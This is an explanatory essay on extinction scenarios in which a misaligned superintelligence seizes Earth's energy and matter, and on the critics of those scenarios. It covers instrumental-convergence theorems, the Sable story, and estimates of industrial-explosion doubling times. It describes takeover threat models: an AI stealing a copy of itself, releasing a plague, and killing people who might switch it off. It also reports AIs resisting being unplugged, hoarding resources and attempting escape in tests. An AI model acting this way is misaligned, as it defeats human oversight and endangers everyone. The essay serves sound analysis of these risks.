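# Human extinction through a superintelligent AI's use of energy and matter: the scenarios and their critics

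## What are these extinction scenarios, and where do they come from?

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect that a sufficiently capable AI, once out of human control, would kill every human being, possibly without aiming to. In their scenarios, the AI builds more and more power plants, factories and computers until the Earth no longer supports life, roughly as people have wiped out animal species by turning their forests into farmland. Versions of the idea have been in print since at least 2001. The best-known recent one comes at the end of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

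The AI in these scenarios is a *superintelligence*, a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science, engineering and strategy. Nobody has built one. The AI is also *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want. Saying that an AI has goals or "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings. We can say a chess program "wants" to win in the sense that its moves steer the game toward checkmate.

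*Side-effect extinction* is the death of all humans as a by-product of such an AI's projects. The AI would presumably foresee the deaths, but they count as a side effect because it would pursue the same projects for the same reasons on a planet without humans.

A superintelligent AI's use of energy and matter could cause human extinction in three physical ways. Nearly all the energy that machines use on Earth ends up as heat, and enough power plants would make the surface too hot to live on. Solar panels and buildings could take the sunlight and land that crops need. The machines could also consume the matter of the Earth itself, including living things.

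Expert estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone range from zero, for the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, for Yudkowsky, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). These estimates cover extinction by any route, so they are little help in judging how likely it is that a superintelligent AI's use of energy and matter would cause it.

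### Three reasons an AI might kill people

People may be an obstacle to an AI's goals. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once wrote that the more probable danger is a machine that doesn't care much about humanity either way and wipes it out while pursuing something else. People might live on land the AI could use for a factory. They also need a habitable planet, and an AI that has to keep the air at a temperature people can tolerate can run far fewer reactors than one that doesn't.

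The philosopher Nick Bostrom also pointed out in his book *Superintelligence* that people are made of useful matter, which he called "conveniently located atoms", and depend on many other local resources. Losing those resources would be enough to kill them. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage from *The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy and his co-authors, in which an AI's demand for resources escalates. An AI that needs energy takes over the electric grid, and civilisation breaks down. If it needs more, it captures all of the Sun's light. If it needs more computing power, it covers the land with data centres and levels cities for their building material.

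Finally, people may be a threat to the AI. They could try to switch it off, or build a second superintelligence that competes with it for everything it wants. In this scenario the AI kills people deliberately to protect its plans, so their deaths are not a side effect in the sense used above.

These reasons apply at different times. The AI has most reason to remove a threat early, while humans can still do damage, and less as it grows stronger. Its demand for land, energy and matter starts out negligible and grows with every doubling of its industry. Anyone who expects an early, deliberate killing therefore has little need for the scenario in which the oceans boil, which assumes that people are still alive and more or less harmless when large-scale construction begins.

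### From a theorem to paperclips

In the oldest version, a machine with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, turns the whole solar system into a computer to work on it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, supposedly came up with this scenario, but the attribution is second-hand. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) describes it as something Minsky "is said to have created", and the Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that it "possibly" originated with him.

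Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) contains an early written analysis of the case, which he thought could come about in two ways. An AI that serves people might attempt the proof as a favour to someone, without foreseeing that dismantling the planets would spoil the favour. Or the programmers might make the proof the AI's only real goal. Yudkowsky thought the first was unlikely in an AI intelligent enough to dismantle planets, and that the second would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" from the programmers.

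Yet in the same text he counted converting all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, among the intermediate goals that many different final goals would share. He wrote that the gain from converting the last of the matter may be tiny, but would be reason enough if nothing in the AI's goals favored keeping that matter as it is. Much of the later literature gives the same reason.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom replaced the theorem with paperclips. His AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It makes itself more intelligent because intelligence helps it do this, and it eventually turns the Earth and then "increasing portions of space" (quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*) into paperclip factories. The change matters because an AI can finish a proof but can always try to make more paperclips. Yudkowsky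 had already noted that an AI with a one-time goal has no reason even to go on existing after it reaches that goal.

The line most people now associate with the idea comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, and "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". It is an excellent slogan but a slightly misleading summary, because it emphasizes bodies as raw material, when heat or hunger would probably kill people well before any machine used their carbon.

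The physical scenario barely changed between 2001 and 2025, but Yudkowsky became less confident that programmers could choose an AI's goals. In 2001 he wrote that shared intermediate goals were no "killer problem" for an AI built to be friendly. In their 2025 book, he and Soares argued that nobody knows how to get an AI to do what its makers want. Their reason, as summarised in The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025), is that developers grow these systems and do not understand their inner workings.

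### How the story of Sable ends

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a fictional story in which a company named Galvanic trains an AI, Sable, and runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to attack hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable could prove the hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract attention. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a comparison by AI in Context, the video team of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, quotes the passage. Yudkowsky and Soares may or may not have meant it as a reference to Minsky's machine, but it reverses that story, because the theorem is now easy and the danger comes from the AI's other goals.

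Sable steals a copy of itself, gathers money and computing power, and causes the release of a virus that gives people a mild cold and, a month later, cancer. It avoids anything that would kill everyone at once, since it still needs humans to keep the electricity and data centres running. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead. Robots start to fill the vacant jobs, and a shrinking population works alongside them.

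The story's ending begins three years after Sable leaves the laboratory. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the fullest account outside the book. Sable learns how to rewrite itself without changing its goals, and by doing so repeatedly it becomes a superintelligence. It now considers existing robots and reactors crude and turns to molecular engineering, where experiments run fast because parts travel tiny distances. In about a week it has "neo-ribosomes", artificial versions of the ribosomes that assemble proteins in living cells. These use molecules with more covalent bonds, which are strong, so their products are far stiffer than protein. Sable then makes tiny factories as strong as diamond that copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air.

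Sable then designs fusion reactors in which precisely placed magnetic coils guide hydrogen and boron nuclei together. According to The Spectator, the generators copy themselves every hour; according to SuperSummary, it is the factories that might double every hour. In both accounts, the reactors multiply until their number is limited by how fast the planet can shed their heat. Sable lets the Earth warm, and the oceans boil. This allows a burst of extra power generation, because water absorbs a great deal of heat as it turns to steam.

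Anyone who survived that would starve when solar collectors spread everywhere and destroyed the crops, or when a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, cut off the daylight by catching much or all of the Sun's light. In The Spectator, the sky darkens before the oceans boil, while the study guide treats the two as alternatives, either of which would kill anyone who had survived the other. The machines then take apart the Earth and the other solid planets to make computers, factories and interstellar probes. The probes do the same at other stars, where alien life may die before it develops a civilisation. Very distant aliens who managed their own AI better survive, but the galaxies Sable has already taken block their expansion.

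Yudkowsky and Soares think that Sable would likely kill the remaining humans on purpose. If it didn't, they think the heat and darkness would kill people as a side effect. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same two possibilities. A second review in the British magazine The Spectator, *The end is nigh*, attributes the whole extinction to the cancer plague and leaves out the oceans. The story contains all three reasons for killing. The plague weakens people who might resist, and the reactors and collectors then deprive the survivors of a cool climate, sunlight and land.

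### Forecast and illustration

Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to take some parts of this far more seriously than others, and they have been fairly clear about which.

The book's plot is an illustration. Its online *Resources for Part II* says that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that a story with so many choices in it is very unlikely to come true even if each choice is plausible. *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that the story is set in the near future because that was easier to write, and grants that the real future would be stranger and would make a worse story. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that the writers slowed the middle down on purpose. Sable could have gone straight from the first night's run to the last chapter, but readers would have found that less believable.

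Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that humanity will not survive if companies and countries keep racing to build a superintelligence. They hold that one can foresee this outcome without knowing how it will happen, just as one can foresee losing to a much stronger chess program without knowing its moves.

*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls the physical ending an "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. It concedes that each named device is speculative, but expresses confidence in the more general claim that a superintelligence would run close to the physical limits, wherever those lie. For the boiling oceans, it cites a 2000 paper by Robert Freitas on "ecophagy", his word for self-copying machines consuming a planet's ecosystems.

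A best guess about what physics permits is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will happen, and according to the same page, it doesn't matter how close the AI actually gets to the limits. A calculation showing that the oceans could not boil would therefore weaken the last chapter without refuting the book's thesis. It should still matter to any reader whom the last chapter persuaded.

Critics have mostly focused on other parts of the story. Alexander, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25 percent and broadly shares the book's worry, found the story "unnecessarily dramatic". His main complaint is about an invented training method that makes Sable much smarter the more chips it runs on, so that a single AI goes from safe to dangerous overnight. That complaint is about how Sable becomes so capable and doesn't bear on the reactors. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was harsher.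 He told The Spectator that nobody knows how to make machines intelligent, and that robots always take much longer to deploy than people imagine. His point about robots does apply to the ending, because everything in it depends on how fast machines can build more machines.

### The chain of claims

Extinction as a side effect would require that somebody has built a misaligned superintelligence and that people can no longer stop it. Both conditions are contestable, and four more things would also have to be true.

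1. The AI wants resources. Whatever its final goal, it has a use for far more energy and matter than people now command.
2. It can expand fast. Its industry grows to planetary scale before it runs out of something essential, or before people or rival AIs find a way to interfere.
3. The expansion is lethal. It heats, darkens or consumes the Earth so thoroughly that nobody survives anywhere, which is a much higher bar than the collapse of civilisation.
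4. The AI does not spare people. It neither leaves the Earth alone nor keeps some part of it habitable.

Each link has its doubters. Menezes disputes the first, arguing that an AI designed by humans would sooner or later find a way to rewrite its own goal into one that is always perfectly satisfied, and would then do nothing. Brooks's scepticism about robots applies to the second, but it would have to extend to molecular factories to rule out the Sable scenario. On the fourth, Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online *Resources for Chapter 5* that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount, and that humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to any problem it might have. How much care would be enough depends on how much the AI would have to give up to spare people.

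The second and third links are partly questions of engineering and physics, which can be worked out from known quantities such as the sunlight reaching the Earth. The first and fourth concern the motives of a mind that does not exist yet. Any one of heat, darkness or the conversion of matter would be enough for the third link to hold.

A superintelligence could still be dangerous if one step in the chain failed. An AI whose factories grew slowly, or whose reactors never warmed the planet by more than a degree, could still kill people because they threatened it, as Sable probably does.

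## Why would an AI that is indifferent to people want the Earth's resources?

Energy and matter help with almost anything an AI might try to do, so it could want them without any interest in people. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm unless its designers take great care. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 presentation, was a chess-playing robot that he compared to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot resists being unplugged because it can't win games while it is switched off. It also breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals resources.

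In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom used the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. He combined it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to fill out tax returns, but they do it because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. A superintelligence might want power plants for the same kind of reason, without feeling any urge to have them.

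To get from there to side-effect extinction, four things have to be true of the AI.

1. It has goals about the world outside itself.
2. More energy and matter would help with nearly any such goal.
3. It never reaches a point where it has enough.
4. Nothing in its goals protects people.

An AI that wanted only some extra energy could buy electricity like any other customer. The extinction scenarios require an AI that still wants more after it has outgrown everything humanity has built, so they depend heavily on whether the AI would ever have enough.

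### An AI that satisfies itself

Menezes thinks that a designed superintelligence would end up doing nothing, and he illustrates this with a sliding-block puzzle. An AI earns 100 points for putting eight numbered tiles in order and loses a point for each move. In his example, the best possible score is 98, for a two-move solution. If the AI can also rewrite the scoring rule, it can give itself an infinite score for any arrangement, so it has no reason to move the tiles. Its designers could try to stop it from changing the rule, but a superintelligence would presumably find a way around their safeguards.

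In 2008 Omohundro discussed whether an AI would tamper with its own measure of success instead of doing its task. This is known as *wireheading*, after rats that had wires in their pleasure centres and pressed a button instead of eating. He thought it depended on how the designers formulate the goal. A chess robot whose goal is to maximise a count of wins in its memory will simply change the count, but one whose goal is to win games would achieve nothing by doing so. Bostrom made a similar point about an AI rewriting the goal itself. The AI would judge the change by its current goal, and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can foresee that it would make none if it changed its goal to one that left it content to be idle.

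Menezes's argument requires an AI that values the score rather than the thing the score measures. Nobody knows which of these training would lead a superintelligence to value. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), also deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI's goals could drift, though not necessarily toward idleness.

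Menezes allows one dangerous exception. Before the AI learns to rewrite its own scoring rule, it might set off an evolutionary process, and he expects evolved systems to put their own persistence above everything else. The better the designers protect the rule, the more time there is for this to happen.

### What the theorems prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mathematically models an AI that takes whatever is useful to it. The model divides the universe into regions. The AI has a *utility function*, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes it prefers. Total utility is the sum of the regions' utilities, U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ, and the AI is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there.

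Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an AI is indifferent to the region where humans live, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region when two conditions hold. The first is that the AI can get more resources out of the region than it puts in. The second is that the surplus would let it do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources.

In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The AI can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except the human one, to which it is indifferent. As long as the other regions start with enough 0s to flip, it burns every bit in the human region, or all but one.

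Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their proofs are easy, but the proofs answer a common objection, that an AI would have no reason to bother with us because the Sun offers far more energy than the Earth's living things. The AI can take both. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that what matters is whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract. The model is limited, though, because it assumes an AI that literally maximises, which no real system could do, and it assumes the AI's indifference to people rather than deriving it.

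Other researchers have asked what to expect from an AI whose goals we don't know. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, it is better to keep options open. For example, suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off for good or enter a room with nine places to settle. If we assign ten different values to these ten outcomes at random, the best one is in the room nine times out of ten, so most such agents would avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents like these would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

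David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), thinks the theorem is a poor guide to real AIs. He replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has a thousand states, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there, which would make AI safety implausibly easy. If a clever AI would instead see that a thousand ways of counting sheep are much the same, then the number of states doesn't reliably predict its behaviour.

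Thorstad also objects to treating values as if they were assigned at random. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the fact that we can describe the reverse preference doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with it. Similarly, an AI's values come from training, so the number of bad values it could have had is a poor guide to the chance that it has one of them.

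Turner has since criticized his own result. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the theorems, he says that the post's narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it misrepresents the role of rewards in training.

### Useful to have, worth pursuing

J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to an agent without being worth the time it takes to get. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one because he would rather spend the time on other things. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire advanced technology or hoard resources, since doing so would only delay the milk.

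Gallow also draws an AI's desires at random and asks which choices it would then prefer. In a one-off decision between two acts, the AI is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is more likely to choose an act with predictable consequences, because such an act tends to be either very good or very bad according to its desires, while the possible outcomes of an uncertain act average out. This bias can be small. In one of his illustrations, the AI chooses three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. He also finds biases toward keeping its present desires and toward having more choices later, but none toward acquiring resources as such.

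However, a one-off decision is a poor test because resources are useful for what comes later. In a series of decisions, Gallow sees a bias towards seeking power, because it opens up more possible plans, and a bias against it, because those plans leave more to chance. He says he has no idea which is stronger.

Gallow's examples also depend on exactly what the AI wants. He imagines one that calculates digits of pi and would rather not take time off to repurpose humanity's atoms. That makes sense if the AI wants to be calculating right now. If it wants to calculate as many digits as possible in the long run, it would get many more by first spending a few years building computers. A superintelligence that ran only errands with a deadline, like getting the milk, would have little reason to expand, but a single open-ended goal could be enough to give it one.

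In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney defends part of the claim against Gallow and against an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the first option as the second.

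But many options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible futures. One option lets the AI rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one future three times as likely as each of the others, giving that future a probability of 3/12 and the rest 1/12 each. An AI whose goals are met in every future but one should choose the first option, which makes success certain, over the second, which gives it a chance of 11/12. An AI whose goals are met in only one future should choose the second, which gives it a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9. So we can't say which option an AI would choose without knowing something about its goals.

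An agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is in a good position whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict little about AIs that have many rivals of similar strength, but considerably more about an AI with a good chance of controlling everything, which is the kind in the extinction scenarios. He makes an exception for an AI that can already expect a very good outcome without seeking power, or that would have to sacrifice a lot to seek it.

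### A thousand paperclips

Suppose an AI has a single, modest goal, which is for at least 1,000 paperclips to exist. Its utility is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, so the expected utility of any plan is the probability that the plan succeeds. The AI makes the paperclips, counts them, and is 99.9999 percent sure that there are at least 1,000.

An AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips could keep using resources after its count reaches a million, because it can't be quite certain that it has succeeded. Its camera might be faulty, or some of the clips might not meet the definition. More clips would raise the probability of success a little, and so would better sensors. Because the goal doesn't penalize using steel or energy, any increase in that probability, however small, justifies using any amount of both. Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence*, as the economist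 Joshua Gans reports in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). Even an AI that must make *exactly* a million clips, and so can't make spares, could keep using resources to find better ways of counting them.

The argument depends on the AI losing no utility when it uses resources. Suppose it instead loses a billionth of a unit of utility for every tonne of material it uses. It can gain at most a millionth of a unit from more checking, so it would use no more than 1,000 tonnes for that purpose, which is hardly a threat to the oceans. Similarly, if taking over the world carried more than a one-in-a-million chance of losing the clips, the AI would do better to leave the world alone.

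Another proposal, which goes back to Herbert Simon in 1956, is to build an AI that *satisfices*, which means it carries out any plan that is good enough rather than looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe. One very reliable way to get 1,000 paperclips is to build a second, powerful AI that pursues them without restraint, and a satisficer could choose that plan. But it would have no particular reason to prefer it to buying a few boxes of paperclips, which would also be good enough.

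Bostrom's argument shows that limiting the number of paperclips doesn't automatically limit the resources an AI would use to make sure it had made them, but I think it is much less convincing as a prediction. It requires an AI with exactly one goal and no penalty for anything it does or uses. Even a slight preference for using fewer resources would stop the expansion long before it reached the scale of a planet.

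### Wanting some and wanting all

Thorstad separates three claims: that power would be useful to an AI, that the AI would pursue it, and that the AI would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money enough to work for a salary, but far fewer would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Extinction as a side effect requires a similarly extreme case, in which the AI wants so many resources that taking them makes the Earth uninhabitable.

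The obvious reply is that people settle for a salary because they have scruples that a misaligned AI would lack. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the fate of humanity, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything else. He grants that training often goes somewhat wrong, but finds no good argument that it would go that wrong.

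His evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Soares has a good answer to this kind of evidence in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Chatbots recommend sleep when asked what to tell a person with symptoms of psychosis, but in real conversations some have encouraged the person's delusions. A model can give the right answer when asked and still act differently, so Thorstad's conversation is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. But the psychosis cases don't show indifference to human survival either.

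### An AI with a control problem of its own

Gans accepts that a paperclip-making AI might want everything but argues that it wouldn't try to get it. His model is a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can seize the possessions of anyone weaker. The AI starts with no strength but can use resources to gain some. If each increase in strength, up to the level of the strongest human, brings in more resources than it uses, the AI ends up with everything.

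Gans then assumes that AIs can improve only by building other, specialised AIs with goals of their own. To become powerful, the paperclip maker would have to switch on an AI whose goal is to accumulate power. That AI would soon be stronger than its maker and would take its maker's resources too, leaving the paperclip maker with no paperclips. The paperclip maker is therefore in the same position as the humans who built it, and if it is intelligent enough to see this, it leaves the power-seeking AI switched off. It can still build research AIs, which it can control, and it gets its materials through voluntary trade.

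This argument is elegant, but it depends entirely on its assumption. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, learns to do this shortly before it starts building reactors. Gans doubts that an AI would find controlling a stronger AI much easier than humans do, but he leaves open whether an AI could keep its goals while improving itself.

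His model also leaves out pollution. In it, people lose out only when someone stronger seizes their resources, so he concludes that an AI limited to trade can't make them worse off. But an AI could buy all its land and fuel and still overheat the planet with the power plants it built.

### What current models do

In some tests, existing AI systems have behaved as though they were protecting goals. In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, which found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Soares said in 2025 that models had tried to escape from the lab under certain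 test conditions but were nowhere near succeeding.

These results make it harder to dismiss Omohundro's and Bostrom's prediction that AIs would protect their goals and themselves, but they provide very little evidence about whether an AI would expand across the planet. A model can protect a goal that needs hardly any resources, and one that escapes from a test may do so only to finish its task. Researchers also can't observe whether a model would stop at one power plant or build a million, because no current model is in a position to build even one. For the same reason, the fact that none has tried isn't very reassuring.

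## How fast could machines build more machines?

A factory that makes robots can use some of them to build a second factory. The two factories can then build two more, and output keeps doubling until something runs short. An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. The whole set of mines, smelters, power plants, chip factories and assembly lines has to be able to make another set, but no single robot has to copy itself.

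The speed depends on the *doubling time*, the time a growing quantity such as installed power takes to double. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Reaching a petawatt (PW), or a thousand trillion watts, would take between five and six doublings. If power doubled every 25 years, this would take about 140 years, and people would have plenty of time to notice and object. If it doubled every year, it would take less than six years.

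Today a shortage of workers prevents this kind of growth. Damon Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that building many more factories now would be useless because nobody would be available to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. If robots could do all the physical work, industry could make its own workers and put nearly everything it produced into expansion.

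### A first doubling in about a year

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect an industrial explosion to have three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and telling them what to do. They guess that this would make workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as office jobs disappeared. Multiplied together, these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold, but only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

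In the second stage, robots replace all the factory workers. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost anything, if such machines are possible.

For the second stage, they estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming today's hardware and plenty of AI to control it. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. A billion-dollar factory that makes a billion dollars' worth of equipment a year could pay for a copy of itself in a year. US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four, so they estimate roughly a year or less.

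The other way is to ask how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

A doubling time of five months is too optimistic because the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory, which its owner can spread over perhaps ten years. A robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories almost at once and would have to build them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about one year because AI would also do the engineering and office work cheaply.

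These are loose estimates from a self-described "rough research note". The main text gives the initial doubling time as about a year, while the end of the appendix gives it as "on the order of a few years".

Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. They use animals with brains to estimate an upper limit on the growth rate. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

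Rats are a poor model for a whole economy, though, because they can double in six weeks if somebody else supplies the grain, whereas the machines would have to expand their own power supply, mines and chip factories just as quickly. Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate the fall in costs until robots use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Depending on the learning rate they assume, the doubling time by then is a few days, a few hours or less than a second. No industry could copy itself in under a second, so the extrapolation has gone too far in at least that case.

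### What the industrial tables imply

Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a more careful estimate from *input-output tables*. These record what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The most recent detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns.

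The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Suppose the only product is a machine that makes machines, and each one makes 0.6 of another machine a year after replacing whatever wears out. If the economy reinvests everything, it grows at a rate of 0.6 per year and doubles in about 14 months.

When an economy makes hundreds of products, its growth rate also depends on the proportions in which it makes them, because steel is useless without machine tools to shape it. Von Neumann's maximum is the growth rate of the mix that expands fastest. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, calculates that machinery makes up 17 percent of output in that mix, compared with 1 percent in the present US economy.

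The table shows how the rate changes as he adds one complication after another, with factories running day and night as they might in wartime.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and AI needs data centres | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
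| Buildings and equipment take time to come into use | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The last row matters less for an AI that is indifferent to people, because such an AI would have no reason to divert steel and electricity to their comfort. Binder also writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. But in his own table, the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18 if robots cost ten times as much and each job needs ten times as much computing.

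Most of these rates depend on fossil fuels. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy running on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 per year instead of 0.79, and one running on nuclear power would grow at 0.50.

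Binder summarises this as a doubling time closer to two years than one. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high. But an AI that didn't care about the climate could burn coal instead.

The present economy would also need time to change over, since it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Starting small would delay an AI less than one might expect. In a simplified version of the calculation, an automated sector that receives 13 percent of US output each year as investment matches the rest of the economy after about five years, while one that receives 0.1 percent takes about twelve.

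In the estimates so far, robots do every job the way people do it now. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets industries choose the best methods that exist or once existed, and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Firms no longer need offices or vehicles with driver's cabs. They can also build flimsier machines, because a machine built to last thirty years wastes material if the economy doubles every year. Some old methods become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill used many more workers than a modern one but less machinery, so it becomes the better choice once labour costs almost nothing.

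### Energy payback time

An AI that could design new technology might grow its industry much faster than this, but it would still need energy to build power plants. The *energy payback time* of a power system is the time it needs to produce as much energy as it took to build.

Suppose a solar panel takes 10 units of energy to make and produces 1 unit a day, giving it an energy payback time of ten days. A thousand panels produce 1,000 units a day, enough to make 100 more panels. The number of panels therefore grows by 10 percent a day and doubles in about a week. It can't double sooner, even with unlimited labour, land and machinery, because there is no more energy to make panels with. In general, the doubling time is at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the payback time.

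Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so an economy that ran on them could not double in less than about eight months. Most of their material is there to help them survive decades outdoors. Binder designed a panel to last only one year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a kind of crystal that absorbs light very well, generate the electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

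A square metre of this film takes about 4.1 million joules to make. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts, or 40 joules per second, so it would generate that much energy in about 28 hours.

Replacing the energy used to build the rest of the system takes far longer. Factories need power at night and may be far from the sunniest land, so Binder adds cables, voltage converters, a 1,000-kilometre transmission line and batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron. The total is 0.9 million joules for each watt delivered, which takes a little over ten days to replace. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into the cables, converters and line.

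He then counts the energy needed to build the factories. An aluminium smelter normally runs for decades, so each tonne of metal bears only a tiny share of the energy it took to build the smelter. If industry doubles every two weeks, though, most smelters are new and have made very little metal, and the share is much larger. At a growth rate of *g* per day, the average machine is 1/*g* days old. For the 1,000-kilometre grid, the payback time in days becomes

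10.4 + 154*g*.

The growth rate can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, so the fastest possible rate, *g*, satisfies *g* = 1/(10.4 + 154*g*), which gives about 5.4 percent a day. At that rate, the factories add about eight days to the payback time, and the economy doubles every 13 days. Delays in building the factories and processing materials raise the minimum doubling time to 16 days. Binder made the same calculation for three other designs.

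| Solar power system | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time with factories | Shortest doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

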